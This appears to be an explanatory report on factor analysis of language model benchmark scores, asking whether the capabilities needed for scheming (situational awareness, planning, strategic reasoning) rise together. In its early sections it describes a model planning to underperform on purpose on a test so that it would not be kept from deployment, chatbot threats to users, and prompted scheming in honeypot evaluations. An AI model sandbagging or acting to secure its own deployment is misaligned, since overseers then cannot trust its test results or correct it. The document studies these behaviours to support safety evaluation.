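# The General Factor in Language Model Capabilities and Whether the Components of Scheming Can Be Separated

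## Scheming and the capabilities it needs

In AI safety research, scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers do not endorse while appearing to behave as intended. To do this, a system would need situational awareness (some knowledge of its own position), planning (finding a course of action that reaches the goal) and strategic reasoning (anticipating how its overseers will respond). Large language models have improved at many things at once, and it is not obvious whether these three abilities are part of that general improvement or develop separately.

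The question becomes practical when a developer runs a newly trained model through the usual benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Suppose the new model scores far higher than the last one in science, mathematics and programming, but the developer has not yet tested it for the three abilities above. The developer must then decide whether to assume that those abilities have improved sharply too.

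A capability can improve sharply from one model to the next. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 planning problems and the later GPT-5 solved 205. These scores don't show whether GPT-5 was also better at recognizing when it was being tested. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe two ways a developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability. It can test every relevant capability, which is slow and expensive, or it can show that poor results on the tests it has run reliably predict poor results on the tests it hasn't. They warn that transfer between related tasks "is often not straightforward".

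### What counts as scheming

Balesni and colleagues define a scheming system as one that is misaligned (its objectives differ from those its developers intended), covert and strategic. A system must have all three properties to count. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, which its developers did not intend, but it did so openly, so it was not scheming by this definition. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word more narrowly, for systems that perform well in training specifically in order to gain power later. The wider definition fits this report better because it also covers a model that starts to scheme only after its release.

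Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, reproduce reasoning by Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 that comes close to scheming. The model had read documentation stating that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It worked out the correct answers, then planned to submit enough wrong ones to stay under a 50% limit. It then reconsidered because the situation looked like a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct answers. Recognising the test took situational awareness, working out what the evaluators would do with a high score took strategic reasoning, and arranging the wrong answers took a little planning. Kovařík and colleagues point out that none of this depends on consciousness. A system only needs to behave as if it reasoned strategically, and words like "know" and "expect" don't have to mean more than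 that.

### Three component capabilities

Goals aside, these three abilities are roughly the ones named across several accounts of scheming, though no single account lists exactly these three. Kovařík and colleagues name misalignment, strategic reasoning and situational awareness. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk on experiments at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Meinke (2025) names goal-directedness, situational awareness and the ability to conclude that deception serves the goal. Balesni and colleagues include "complex, multi-step plans" in their definition of scheming. It helps to have a task for each ability that requires little of the other two.

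*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, together with its ability to use that knowledge. It includes a general understanding of how developers train, test and deploy models, and a particular running copy's ability to tell which of these is happening to it now. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. One kind of item in *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolates this ability fairly well, because the model doesn't have to find a sequence of steps or outguess an opponent. It reads a passage of text and judges whether its answer would probably feed into an evaluation of its capabilities.

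*Planning* is finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal under constraints. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of getting a package from Paris to London by loading it onto a truck, driving there and unloading it. Their test problems have the same form but are far longer, with up to 477 blocks to rearrange in one puzzle, and a program can check every step of a proposed solution. Nobody in the problem reacts to what the model does, and the model doesn't need to know anything about itself or even what a truck is. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 of the 360 problems, compared with 245 with the names intact. GPT-5 fell further, from 205 to 152, so for some models an ordinary planning score partly reflects familiarity with the vocabulary.

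*Strategic reasoning* is choosing an action based on how one expects other agents to respond. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested it with a number-guessing game from behavioural economics. Eleven players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks about 33. If the others reason this way too, the best choice is about 22, and another step of reasoning lowers it to about 15. A player who reasons *k* steps deep picks 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which shrinks towards 0. The game takes a single move, which can be made well without knowing whether the player making it is a person or a program. Kader and Lee stress that skill in mathematics or coding does not by itself imply skill in games of this kind.

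Most real tasks need more than one of these capabilities. Chess, for example, needs both planning and strategic reasoning. Researchers also draw the boundaries between capabilities differently. Li and colleagues count a block-stacking planning task as one of four functions that make up situational awareness, alongside causal inference, the recognition of misuse and the evaluation item described above. Some of the correlation between their situational awareness score and a planning benchmark would therefore come from their definition, which already includes planning.

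### Carlsmith's requirements

Carlsmith, who gives the most detailed account of what scheming requires, starts with situational awareness. A model has this when it understands that it is a model in a training process, what that process will reward, and the basic nature of the world around it. Part of this is general knowledge, such as how machine learning works. The rest is knowledge about the model itself, such as which system it is, who is training it and on what signal. He expects certain advanced systems, particularly those that do real-world tasks on the live internet, to acquire such knowledge unless developers actively prevent it, because the knowledge is useful for those tasks and the information is available to them.

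His other requirements concern goals. The model must care about what happens after the "episode", roughly the period over which training pushes it to optimise. It must also aim at high reward during training as part of a strategy for gaining power, because it believes this will better serve its longer-term goals.

Goals are not capabilities, so they do not enter a factor analysis of test scores, which finds a few dimensions that account for the differences in how well models did on many tests. Caring about next year does not in itself make a model better or worse at anything. The strategy also requires ability, though, because a schemer has to reason backwards from a distant goal to the usefulness of behaving well now, and watch for opportunities to defect. Carlsmith suggests that this extra reasoning, which falls here under planning and strategic reasoning, might count against schemers in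 training. He does not list planning separately because he assumes that the systems he discusses already make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers use the same distinction when measuring AI systems in general. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The 28 propensities it sets out to measure include need for power and Machiavellianism.

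Capabilities and propensities also differ mathematically. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats a capability as an underlying property that raises the chance of success as it increases. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. In the paper's example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, though the second is worth more than either. Models therefore can't be ranked from worse to better by how cautious they are, as they can by a capability.

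Balesni and colleagues make this distinction when they estimate risk. They multiply the probability that a system can scheme by the probability that it will if it can, and then by the probability that the result is an unacceptable outcome. Carlsmith's best-known estimate is of the second probability. His gut estimate was a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human model, trained by standard methods, would be performing well largely as a way of seeking power.

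A test of behaviour can easily confuse a model's ability to scheme with its tendency to do so. In Google DeepMind's *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, from May 2026, researchers gave Gemini models coding tasks in the company's own research code, with opportunities to misbehave. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged agency or supplied a hidden goal. They must therefore have had at least some of the ability already, and a clean record without those prompts would have been poor evidence of inability. It can also be a mistake to infer greater ability from more frequent scheming. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes more scheming by more capable models, but a higher rate could come from greater ability, a stronger tendency, or both. Scores on tasks that a model is trying to get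 right are better evidence of whether the three capabilities rise together.

### Scores, variance and correlation

The claim that abilities "rise together" is numerical. The table gives invented scores for five models on a science test and a planning test.

| Model | Science score | Planning score | Science, standardised | Planning, standardised | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 15 | −1.5 | −1.25 | 1.875 |
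| B | 55 | 30 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 65 | 35 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| E | 75 | 75 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.625 |

The average science score is 60 and the average planning score is 40. *Variance* measures how widely scores spread around their average. It is calculated by squaring each model's distance from the average and then averaging the squares, which gives 100 for science and 400 for planning. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is 10 for science and 20 for planning. A *standardised score* puts hard and easy tests on the same scale by measuring how far a model is above or below the average in standard deviations. Model E is 1.5 standard deviations above average in science and 1.75 above in planning.

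The *correlation* between the tests is the average of the products in the last column, which is about 0.93. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that models above average on one test are above average on the other by a similar number of standard deviations, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation between the scores. *Rank correlation* is the same calculation using each model's rank instead of its score. E ranks first, B fourth and A last on both tests, and only C and D swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.90. Rank correlation is useful because equal gains on a benchmark are seldom equally hard. Going from 90 to 95 may be much harder than going from 50 to 55, but ranks depend only on the order of the scores.

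Even with a correlation of 0.93, the prediction for a single model can be well off. The best-fit line for predicting planning from science across these five models gives D a planning score of 49, but D scored 35. The correlation also depends heavily on which models are included. Without A and E, the weakest and the strongest, it drops to 0.33. A developer comparing its newest model with close rivals is working with something more like this narrower range of models.

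### Thresholds and the two possible answers

A safety framework sets out how a developer will handle severe risks. A *capability threshold* is a level of a capability at which the framework requires further assessment or safeguards. A framework could have one threshold for general capability or a separate one for each component of scheming, and Google DeepMind's framework already tracks situational awareness. Balesni and colleagues suggest evaluating models at regular intervals of general capability, and evaluating extra models in between if a new design brings a large jump in capability. They add that this works only if the relevant capabilities grow predictably as models scale.

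Whether they do depends on why the scores correlate. Situational awareness, planning and strategic reasoning may be one ability measured several ways. Researchers have found a general factor in language models' benchmark scores, and on this view the three components are largely measures of that factor. The developer in the opening case should then assume that all three have jumped, and a model would tend to cross separate thresholds for them at about the same time.

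The other answer is that they are separate abilities that have so far risen together. Developers have made successive models larger and trained them on more data and a wider range of tasks, which could raise separate abilities at the same time. If so, a different way of training could raise one without raising the others, and general scores would not reveal it. The table above is consistent with either answer. The answer may also differ among the three components. Planning might follow general capability closely, while situational awareness might depend more on what a developer has taught the model about itself.

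## What a general factor is

Psychologists were asking whether ability is one thing or several long before language models existed. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared how boys at an English preparatory school ranked on six measures. Four were the school subjects classics, French, English and mathematics. The other two were musical talent and the ability to tell apart two notes of almost the same pitch, which people at the time attributed more to the senses than to the intellect. All 15 pairs of measures correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for music and pitch. Musical talent even correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with telling pitches apart.

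Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, a *positive manifold*. The condition is easy to meet, since even a correlation of 0.05 is enough. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the same definition to language models, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects. He counts a pair of benchmarks only if at least five models have scores on both.

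Spearman concluded that the boys' results all depended on a common "Function (or group of Functions)" and on something specific to each subject. A *general factor*, the modern version of this idea, is a single dimension that researchers estimate from the correlations between tests. Every test correlates positively with the factor, and that correlation is the test's *loading*.

### From a table of scores to one component

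The usual starting point today is principal component analysis. It begins with a score matrix **X**, which has a row for each of *N* models and a column for each of *K* tests. Standardising each column, as in the previous section for science and planning, gives a matrix **Z**. Correlating every pair of columns then gives the *K* × *K* correlation matrix **R** = **Z**ᵀ**Z**/*N*, which has 1s on the diagonal because every test correlates perfectly with itself.

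The next step is to combine each model's standardised scores into a single number, using a weighted sum. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible. Scaling up all the weights would always increase the spread, so the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The weighted sum with the largest variance under this limit is the *first principal component*.

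Its variance is the first *eigenvalue* of the correlation matrix, and its weights form the matching *eigenvector*. (In symbols, **Rw** = λ**w**, where **R** is the correlation matrix, **w** the weights and λ the eigenvalue.) The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and the process continues until there are *K* components. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to *K*. Dividing an eigenvalue by *K* gives the share of the total variance its component accounts for.

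Suppose there are five tests and every pair correlates at 0.7. Because the correlations are all equal, each test gets the same weight, 1/√5 or about 0.447. Before weighting, the variance of the sum of the five scores is the total of all 25 entries in the correlation matrix. Five of these are 1 and twenty are 0.7, so the variance is 19. Weighting multiplies this by 1/5, so the first eigenvalue is 3.8 (also 1 + 4 × 0.7), which is 76% of the total variance of 5.

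The remaining components are contrasts between tests. One is the first test minus the second, with weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2. Its variance is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7)/2 = 0.3, or 6% of the total. Five tests allow four uncorrelated contrasts, each with an eigenvalue of 0.3. The eigenvalues therefore add up to the total variance, 3.8 + 4 × 0.3 = 5.

A model's score on the first component is the weighted sum of its standardised test scores, with a weight of 0.447 on each test. A model one standard deviation above average on all five tests scores 5 × 0.447, or about 2.24. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on two tests, 1 above on a third and 0.5 above on the last two gets the same score. The component predicts a standardised score of 1 on every test for both models. The second model's *residuals*, the parts of its scores that the component does not predict, are therefore +0.5, +0.5,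 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Residuals of this size are ordinary in this example, because their standard deviation is about 0.49. Someone who knew only the general score could not tell the two models apart, even if the last two tests were the ones that mattered for safety.

The units of a general score are also arbitrary. Krakauer rescales his scores so that the lowest-scoring model in his sample gets 0 and the highest gets 100. If a better model were released and added to the sample, the model that now scores 100 would score lower.

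### Why shares from different test sets are hard to compare

Spearman used a different method, but applying the calculation above to his six measures gives a first eigenvalue of about 4.1, or 68% of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) cites a typical share of 40 to 50% for people taking modern tests. The difference is not evidence that the human mind has changed since 1904.

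Part of the problem is the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, the first component's share is

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*.

If every correlation is 0.5, the share is 75% for two tests, 60% for five and 54% for twelve, even though the tests are equally closely related in all three cases. The formula has a second term because each test is itself part of the weighted sum, and this makes up a good deal of the total when there are only a few tests. Even two uncorrelated tests give a share of 50%.

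The share of variance a general factor explains depends on both the tests and the models. Adding a second algebra test to a set that already has one raises the average correlation without revealing anything new about the models. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their twelve tests covered a narrower range than a full set of human intelligence tests, with nothing on spatial ability, and that this may have inflated their general factor. The choice of models can also have a large effect. In the previous section's table, leaving out two models cut a correlation from 0.93 to 0.33.

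### A summary of scores and a model of scores

The first principal component is a summary. It repackages the scores and makes no claim about where they came from. Factor analysis does make a claim, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes as

**x** = **Lf** + **e**.

Here **x** is a model's list of test scores, **f** is its position on one or more unobserved factors, **L** holds the loadings and **e** is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain. With a single factor and standardised scores, each score is the test's loading times the model's position on the factor, plus a remainder specific to that test.

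If the remainders are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 would correlate at 0.54. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a psychometrics textbook chapter, compares the resulting correlation matrix to a multiplication table. This product rule explains a pattern that impressed Spearman. When he put his six measures in the right order, the correlations shrank almost without exception towards the right and the bottom of his correlation table.

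In the five-test example, every correlation is 0.7, so every loading must be √0.7, or about 0.84. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that comes from the factor, which is 70%. The other 30% is specific to that test. Principal component analysis gave 76% for the same data. As Kearns explains, principal component analysis is equivalent to factor analysis with the error term set to zero, so it treats all of the variance as shared. The extra 6 percentage points are test-specific variance included in the weighted sum. The factor model's 70% would stay the same with two tests or twelve, so it is the better figure for comparing test sets of different sizes.

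Researchers use "loading" to mean either a benchmark's correlation with the factor or its weight in the eigenvector. Krakauer's loadings of 0.44 to 0.46 for five benchmarks are eigenvector weights, so they only look weak next to 0.84. Five equal weights would each be 0.447. His first eigenvalue is 4.50, and multiplying the weights by its square root gives correlations of roughly 0.93 to 0.98.

In the five-test example, removing the factor leaves uncorrelated residuals, while removing the first principal component leaves residuals that add up to zero for every model, like the five listed earlier. A model that is above its prediction on one test must then be below it on at least one other, so the residuals correlate at −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests.

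Krakauer removed the first component from his five benchmarks, found that the residuals had an average correlation of −0.24, and interpreted the negative values as trade-offs between abilities. But removing the component would produce almost exactly that average even if there were no trade-offs. Differences between pairs of benchmarks are better evidence. Residuals on his two hardest mathematics and science benchmarks correlated at +0.59, which removing the component doesn't explain, although his sample for this was only 19 models.

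Even with a loading of 0.84, a model's score on a single test can differ a lot from the score predicted from the general factor. The part of the score that the factor doesn't explain has a standard deviation about 0.55 (√0.3) times that of the full score. On the planning test from the previous section, where the standard deviation was 20 points, that is 11 points. Predictions based on a model's exact position on the general factor would often be off by that much or more.

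How much those 11 points matter depends on what they consist of. A test's own variance includes both real ability that the other tests don't measure and *measurement error*, such as the luck of which questions came up. The factor model cannot separate the two unless we also know the test's *reliability*, the share of its variance that is not error. Ilić and Gignac report a median reliability of 0.97 for their tests. On a test that reliable, only 3 of the 30 percentage points would be error and 27 would be specific ability. If the reliability were 0.75, 25 of the 30 would be error and only 5 would be specific ability.

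### Group factors

A single factor is often too simple, and Spearman found this himself when he compared subjects that closely resembled each other. Two tests of Latin correlated with each other at 0.66 and two tests of French at 0.71, while the Latin tests correlated with the French ones at 0.59 on average. He estimated the correlation between what the Latin tests had in common and what the French tests had in common as

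0.59/√(0.66 × 0.71) ≈ 0.86.

Squaring this gives 74%, so about a quarter of what each pair shared was not shared with the other pair. A factor that affects only some of the tests in a set is a *group factor*.

Hierarchical models put group factors below a general one. In a *second-order* model, the general factor affects the group factors, which in turn affect the tests. In a *bifactor* model, the general factor affects every test directly, and the group factors account for what related tests still have in common. Ilić and Gignac first tried a second-order model with four group factors from a theory of human intelligence. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they switched to a bifactor model with a single group factor for knowledge and reading.

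An invented example with two planning tests and two tests of situational awareness shows what can go wrong when researchers look only at the first component. Suppose tests of the same ability correlate at 0.8 and tests of different abilities at 0.5. One bifactor model that produces these numbers exactly divides up each test's variance like this:

| Source of variance | Share of each test's variance | Loading |
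|---|---|---|
| General factor | 50% | 0.71 |
| Group factor (planning or situational awareness) | 30% | 0.55 |
| The test's own remainder | 20% | – |

The eigenvalues of this correlation matrix are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first component accounts for 70% of the variance. The general factor in the model accounts for only 50%. The component's share is larger because it also includes some of the variance from the group factors and some of each test's own variance. Someone who saw only the 70% figure might easily conclude that planning and situational awareness hardly differ.

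*Omega hierarchical* is a statistic designed for this situation. It is the share of the variance in the total score, adding up all the tests, that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / (variance of the total score).

Omega hierarchical is 8/11.2, or 0.71, for the four tests and 17.5/19, or 0.92, for the five-test example, which has no group factors. The second value is higher than the 70% for individual tests because the tests' own remainders partly cancel when the scores are added, while the general factor moves every score in the same direction. For the same reason, omega hierarchical usually rises as more tests are added. Ilić and Gignac's general factor has a value of 0.94 even though it accounts for only 66% of the variance in the tests. A high value means that the total score measures the general factor well, but not necessarily that it is a good guide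 to any one test.

### How many factors to keep

With real scores, the eigenvalues rarely form an obvious pattern, so researchers use rules to decide how many factors to keep. The simplest rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1. A standardised test has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test.

This rule can mislead because chance alone can produce eigenvalues above 1, especially when there are few models. *Parallel analysis* deals with this by comparing the real eigenvalues with eigenvalues from data in which the benchmarks are unrelated. Krakauer shuffled the scores among the models, separately for each benchmark, and recalculated the eigenvalues. After doing this 10,000 times, he kept a component only if its real eigenvalue was larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

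In one of his analyses, with six benchmarks and nine models, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. He would have kept a second factor under the eigenvalue-above-1 rule, but not under parallel analysis, because the cut-off from the shuffled data was 1.92. The first eigenvalue was 3.73, above its cut-off of 2.91. That cut-off was high because there were so few models. Even six unrelated benchmarks would give a first component with more than 48% of the variance about one time in twenty.

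Both rules can also miss real factors. In the four-test example, the data come from a model with a general factor and two group factors, but the second eigenvalue is 0.8, so the eigenvalue-above-1 rule keeps only one factor. The rule is based on a theorem about the *minimum* number of factors. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* adds that such theorems hold strictly only for correlations that follow the factor model exactly, which real ones may not. Parallel analysis would also reject the second component, because the second eigenvalue for four unrelated tests tends to be around 1 or slightly higher. A strong general factor accounts for so much of the variance that a real group factor's eigenvalue can fall below what chance would produce in unrelated tests.

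Something like this seems to have happened with real benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis indicated one factor, but a one-factor model reproduced the correlations poorly, scoring 0.81 on an index of fit where they wanted at least 0.95. Their bifactor model scored 0.98, although they had also allowed three pairs of tests to have correlated remainders, which improves any model's fit. They note that parallel analysis gets the number of factors wrong in about a quarter of cases. Even if a study finds one factor sufficient by these rules, its data may contain group factors that the rules did not detect.

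### A regularity or a cause

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of "general factor". *Psychometric g* is a statistical regularity, the first principal component of a set of test scores. *Psychological g* is a single capacity inside the person or system that causes the scores to correlate. In his 1904 paper, Spearman deliberately left open the nature of his common function, and his phrase "group of Functions" allowed for more than one. He later preferred the causal reading and, according to Science News' *Essence of g*, thought the factor reflected a kind of "mental energy".

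When all the correlations in a matrix are positive (the positive manifold), the weights on its first component must be positive too, so finding a general component is not a separate discovery. The component's eigenvalue measures how strong the pattern is, but neither the pattern nor its strength shows what caused it.

Different causes can also produce exactly the same correlations. The four planning and situational awareness tests fit the bifactor model perfectly, but they fit a model with no general factor just as well. That model has two abilities that correlate at 0.625, and each test has a loading of √0.8 on the ability it measures. Tests of the same ability then correlate at 0.8 and tests of different abilities at 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, as before. No amount of extra data on those four tests could distinguish the two models.

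The common cause might be something other than an ability, such as the developer's budget. Suppose the five tests in the earlier example call on five unrelated skills, and developers with bigger budgets train their models harder on all five. If each skill correlates at 0.84 with budget and is otherwise independent of the rest, every pair of tests correlates at 0.7. Factor analysis then gives the same result as before, but the general factor reflects differences in budget rather than a shared ability in the models. Kearns raises a related concern that the dominant factor in real benchmarks may be a proxy for model size. Psychologists also have several theories of human intelligence in which a positive manifold arises without a single underlying capacity.

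A general factor also describes differences between models, not how any one of them works. If all the models in a sample were equally good at each task, there would be no variance and so no factor, even if each model used one general-purpose mechanism for everything. Conversely, a strong factor across hundreds of models doesn't show that planning and situational awareness use the same mechanism in any particular model.

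The causal reading makes a prediction that the statistical one does not. If a single capacity drives all five scores, improving it should raise all five, including scores on tests the developer never trained for. If the skills are separate and have risen together only because developers trained them together, a developer could raise one without changing the other four. Correlations of 0.7 are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires trying to improve one skill alone.

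## What factor analyses of language models found

Researchers have been applying factor analysis to language models since 2023. They agree that models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but they differ on how many factors there are. Some report one, others three, and one group reports eight. The largest dimension accounts for 33% of the variance in one study and 95% in another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method, models and tests.

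### Early results

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, which ranged from grade-school arithmetic to summarising news articles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They concluded that three factors described the scores best and named them reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three factors together accounted for 82% of the variance, and comprehension, the largest, accounted for 33%.

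Reasoning correlated with comprehension at 0.51 and with language modelling at only 0.22. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). Instruction tuning may therefore improve reasoning while worsening language modelling, though the models also differed in other ways, such as size.

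The sample of 29 models was small for an analysis of 27 tasks, and 17 of the models came from two developers, OpenAI and Cohere. The three-factor model also fitted poorly, scoring 0.61 on a fit index for which Ilić and Gignac wanted at least 0.95. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, sorted the tasks into similar groups, which gives the result some support.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models. They found the general factor described in the previous section, which explained 66% of the variance and had an omega hierarchical of 0.94. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed those that looked like near-copies of others. Most of the remaining models were small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tests were also less varied than you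 might expect from twelve, because nine came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The three composites of MMLU knowledge questions correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the scores of 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) on eight benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. They interpreted the second component as reasoning because it emphasised mathematics and programming, and they interpreted the third as programming.

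They also used the components to predict scores on tests outside the original eight. With equations fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, they could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps instead of answering single questions. This is better evidence than the 97%, because the prediction could easily have failed. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction, so a single general score would have left out useful information.

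### Larger and newer test sets

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, gave 44 tasks to 60 instruction-tuned models and extracted eight factors. These included general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist question answering and graduate-level reasoning. Two language models suggested the factor names after reading summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. The names don't always fit. For example, MMLU loads most heavily on a factor called "entailment and bias".

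Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers the widest mix of abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one general capability score. It kept only the benchmarks created since 2023 and the models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The twelve largest weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

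The second component was only borderline larger than one from random data. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on vision and advanced mathematics, such as VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI connects this to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

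Many models lacked scores on many of the benchmarks. Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which assumes that models with similar scores on some tests would also have similar scores on the others. A factor analysis is partly meant to test that assumption, so some caution about the exact shares is warranted.

Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs, which doesn't require filling any gaps. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two from different categories. Spearman's calculation for Latin and French can be repeated with these figures:

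0.68/√(0.79 × 0.79) ≈ 0.86.

The new figure is 0.86, the same as Spearman's figure for two school languages in 1904. It is rough because it uses medians over many pairs, but it suggests that different categories of benchmark are about as closely related as those two languages were.

Other analyses also found a dominant first factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports 79.4% for a set of frontier models (the most advanced available) and compares this with the 72% that Kearns obtained with a different analysis. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% and found up to three factors larger than chance would produce.

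The table compares the main studies and lists any of the three components of scheming that their tests cover.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result | Scheming components covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, factors may correlate | Three factors, 82% in total | None |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | General factor 66%, one group factor | None |
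| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | First nearly 80%, first three about 97% | None |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis, uncorrelated factors | Eight factors | None |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components | First about half, second borderline | Planning, mixed with other skills |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First 90% | None |

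### One factor, three or eight

Factor analysis determines how much variance a set of factors explains together, but not how to divide that variance among them. In the previous section's example of two planning tests and two situational awareness tests, the first two components account for 70% and 20% of the variance. The first is a general dimension, and the second contrasts planning with situational awareness.

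An analyst can *rotate* these two dimensions, which means replacing them with two mixtures of them that reproduce the correlations equally well. After a rotation of 45 degrees, one dimension has loadings of 0.91 on the planning tests and 0.28 on the situational awareness tests, and the other has the reverse. Each now accounts for 45% of the variance. The total is still 90%, but the tests now appear to measure two equally important abilities instead of one large general dimension and a small contrast.

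Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, so finding three doesn't rule out a general dimension. The formula from the previous section, *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*, gives the first component's share of the variance when all correlations are equal, and the smallest possible share for the same average when they are unequal. With their average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks, the first component must account for at least 58% of the variance, compared with at least 75% for Ilić and Gignac. The correlations in the second study are stronger, but the two results are much more similar than "three factors" and "one general factor" suggest.

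The number of factors Maimon and colleagues found, eight, also depends on how they chose it. They kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 and aimed to explain 85% of the variance. With 44 unrelated tests and only 60 models, chance would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1. The weakest factors also look doubtful because their loadings are low. For example, the highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so that factor explains only 14% of the variance in the test it fits best.

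Maimon and colleagues' eight factors held up when they left out 30% of the models at random. But when they fitted the factors to 48 older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones, the error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. They interpret this as newer models moving within the same set of skills. The larger errors could also mean that newer models have strengths the factors don't capture.

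### Why the largest dimension varies in size

A narrow set of tests makes the general factor look bigger, as the previous section explained. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) is an extreme case, in which the first component accounts for 95.25% of the variance across ten models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI's figure is much lower, about half, and comes from a set of tests that mixes science, mathematics, programming, vision and agentic work.

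The choice of models matters at least as much. In the five-test example from the previous section, general ability accounted for 70% of each test's variance and the first component for 76% of the total. Suppose general ability follows a bell curve and an analyst keeps only the top half of the models. The variance in general ability falls to 36% of what it was, while the variance specific to each test stays the same. The correlation between any two tests then falls from 0.70 to 0.46, and the first component's share from 76% to 57%, even though no model has become more specialised.

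*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) finds that one dimension dominates scores on real leaderboards when the analysis includes every model. Among the top half by average score, the *effective dimensionality*, a measure of how many dimensions the scores are spread over, is between 2.86 and 4.80. Part of this increase must be the effect in the example above, since picking models by average score removes much of the variation in general ability. On 31 more varied benchmarks, however, restricting the sample to the top models lowered the effective dimensionality from 7.12 to 5.71.

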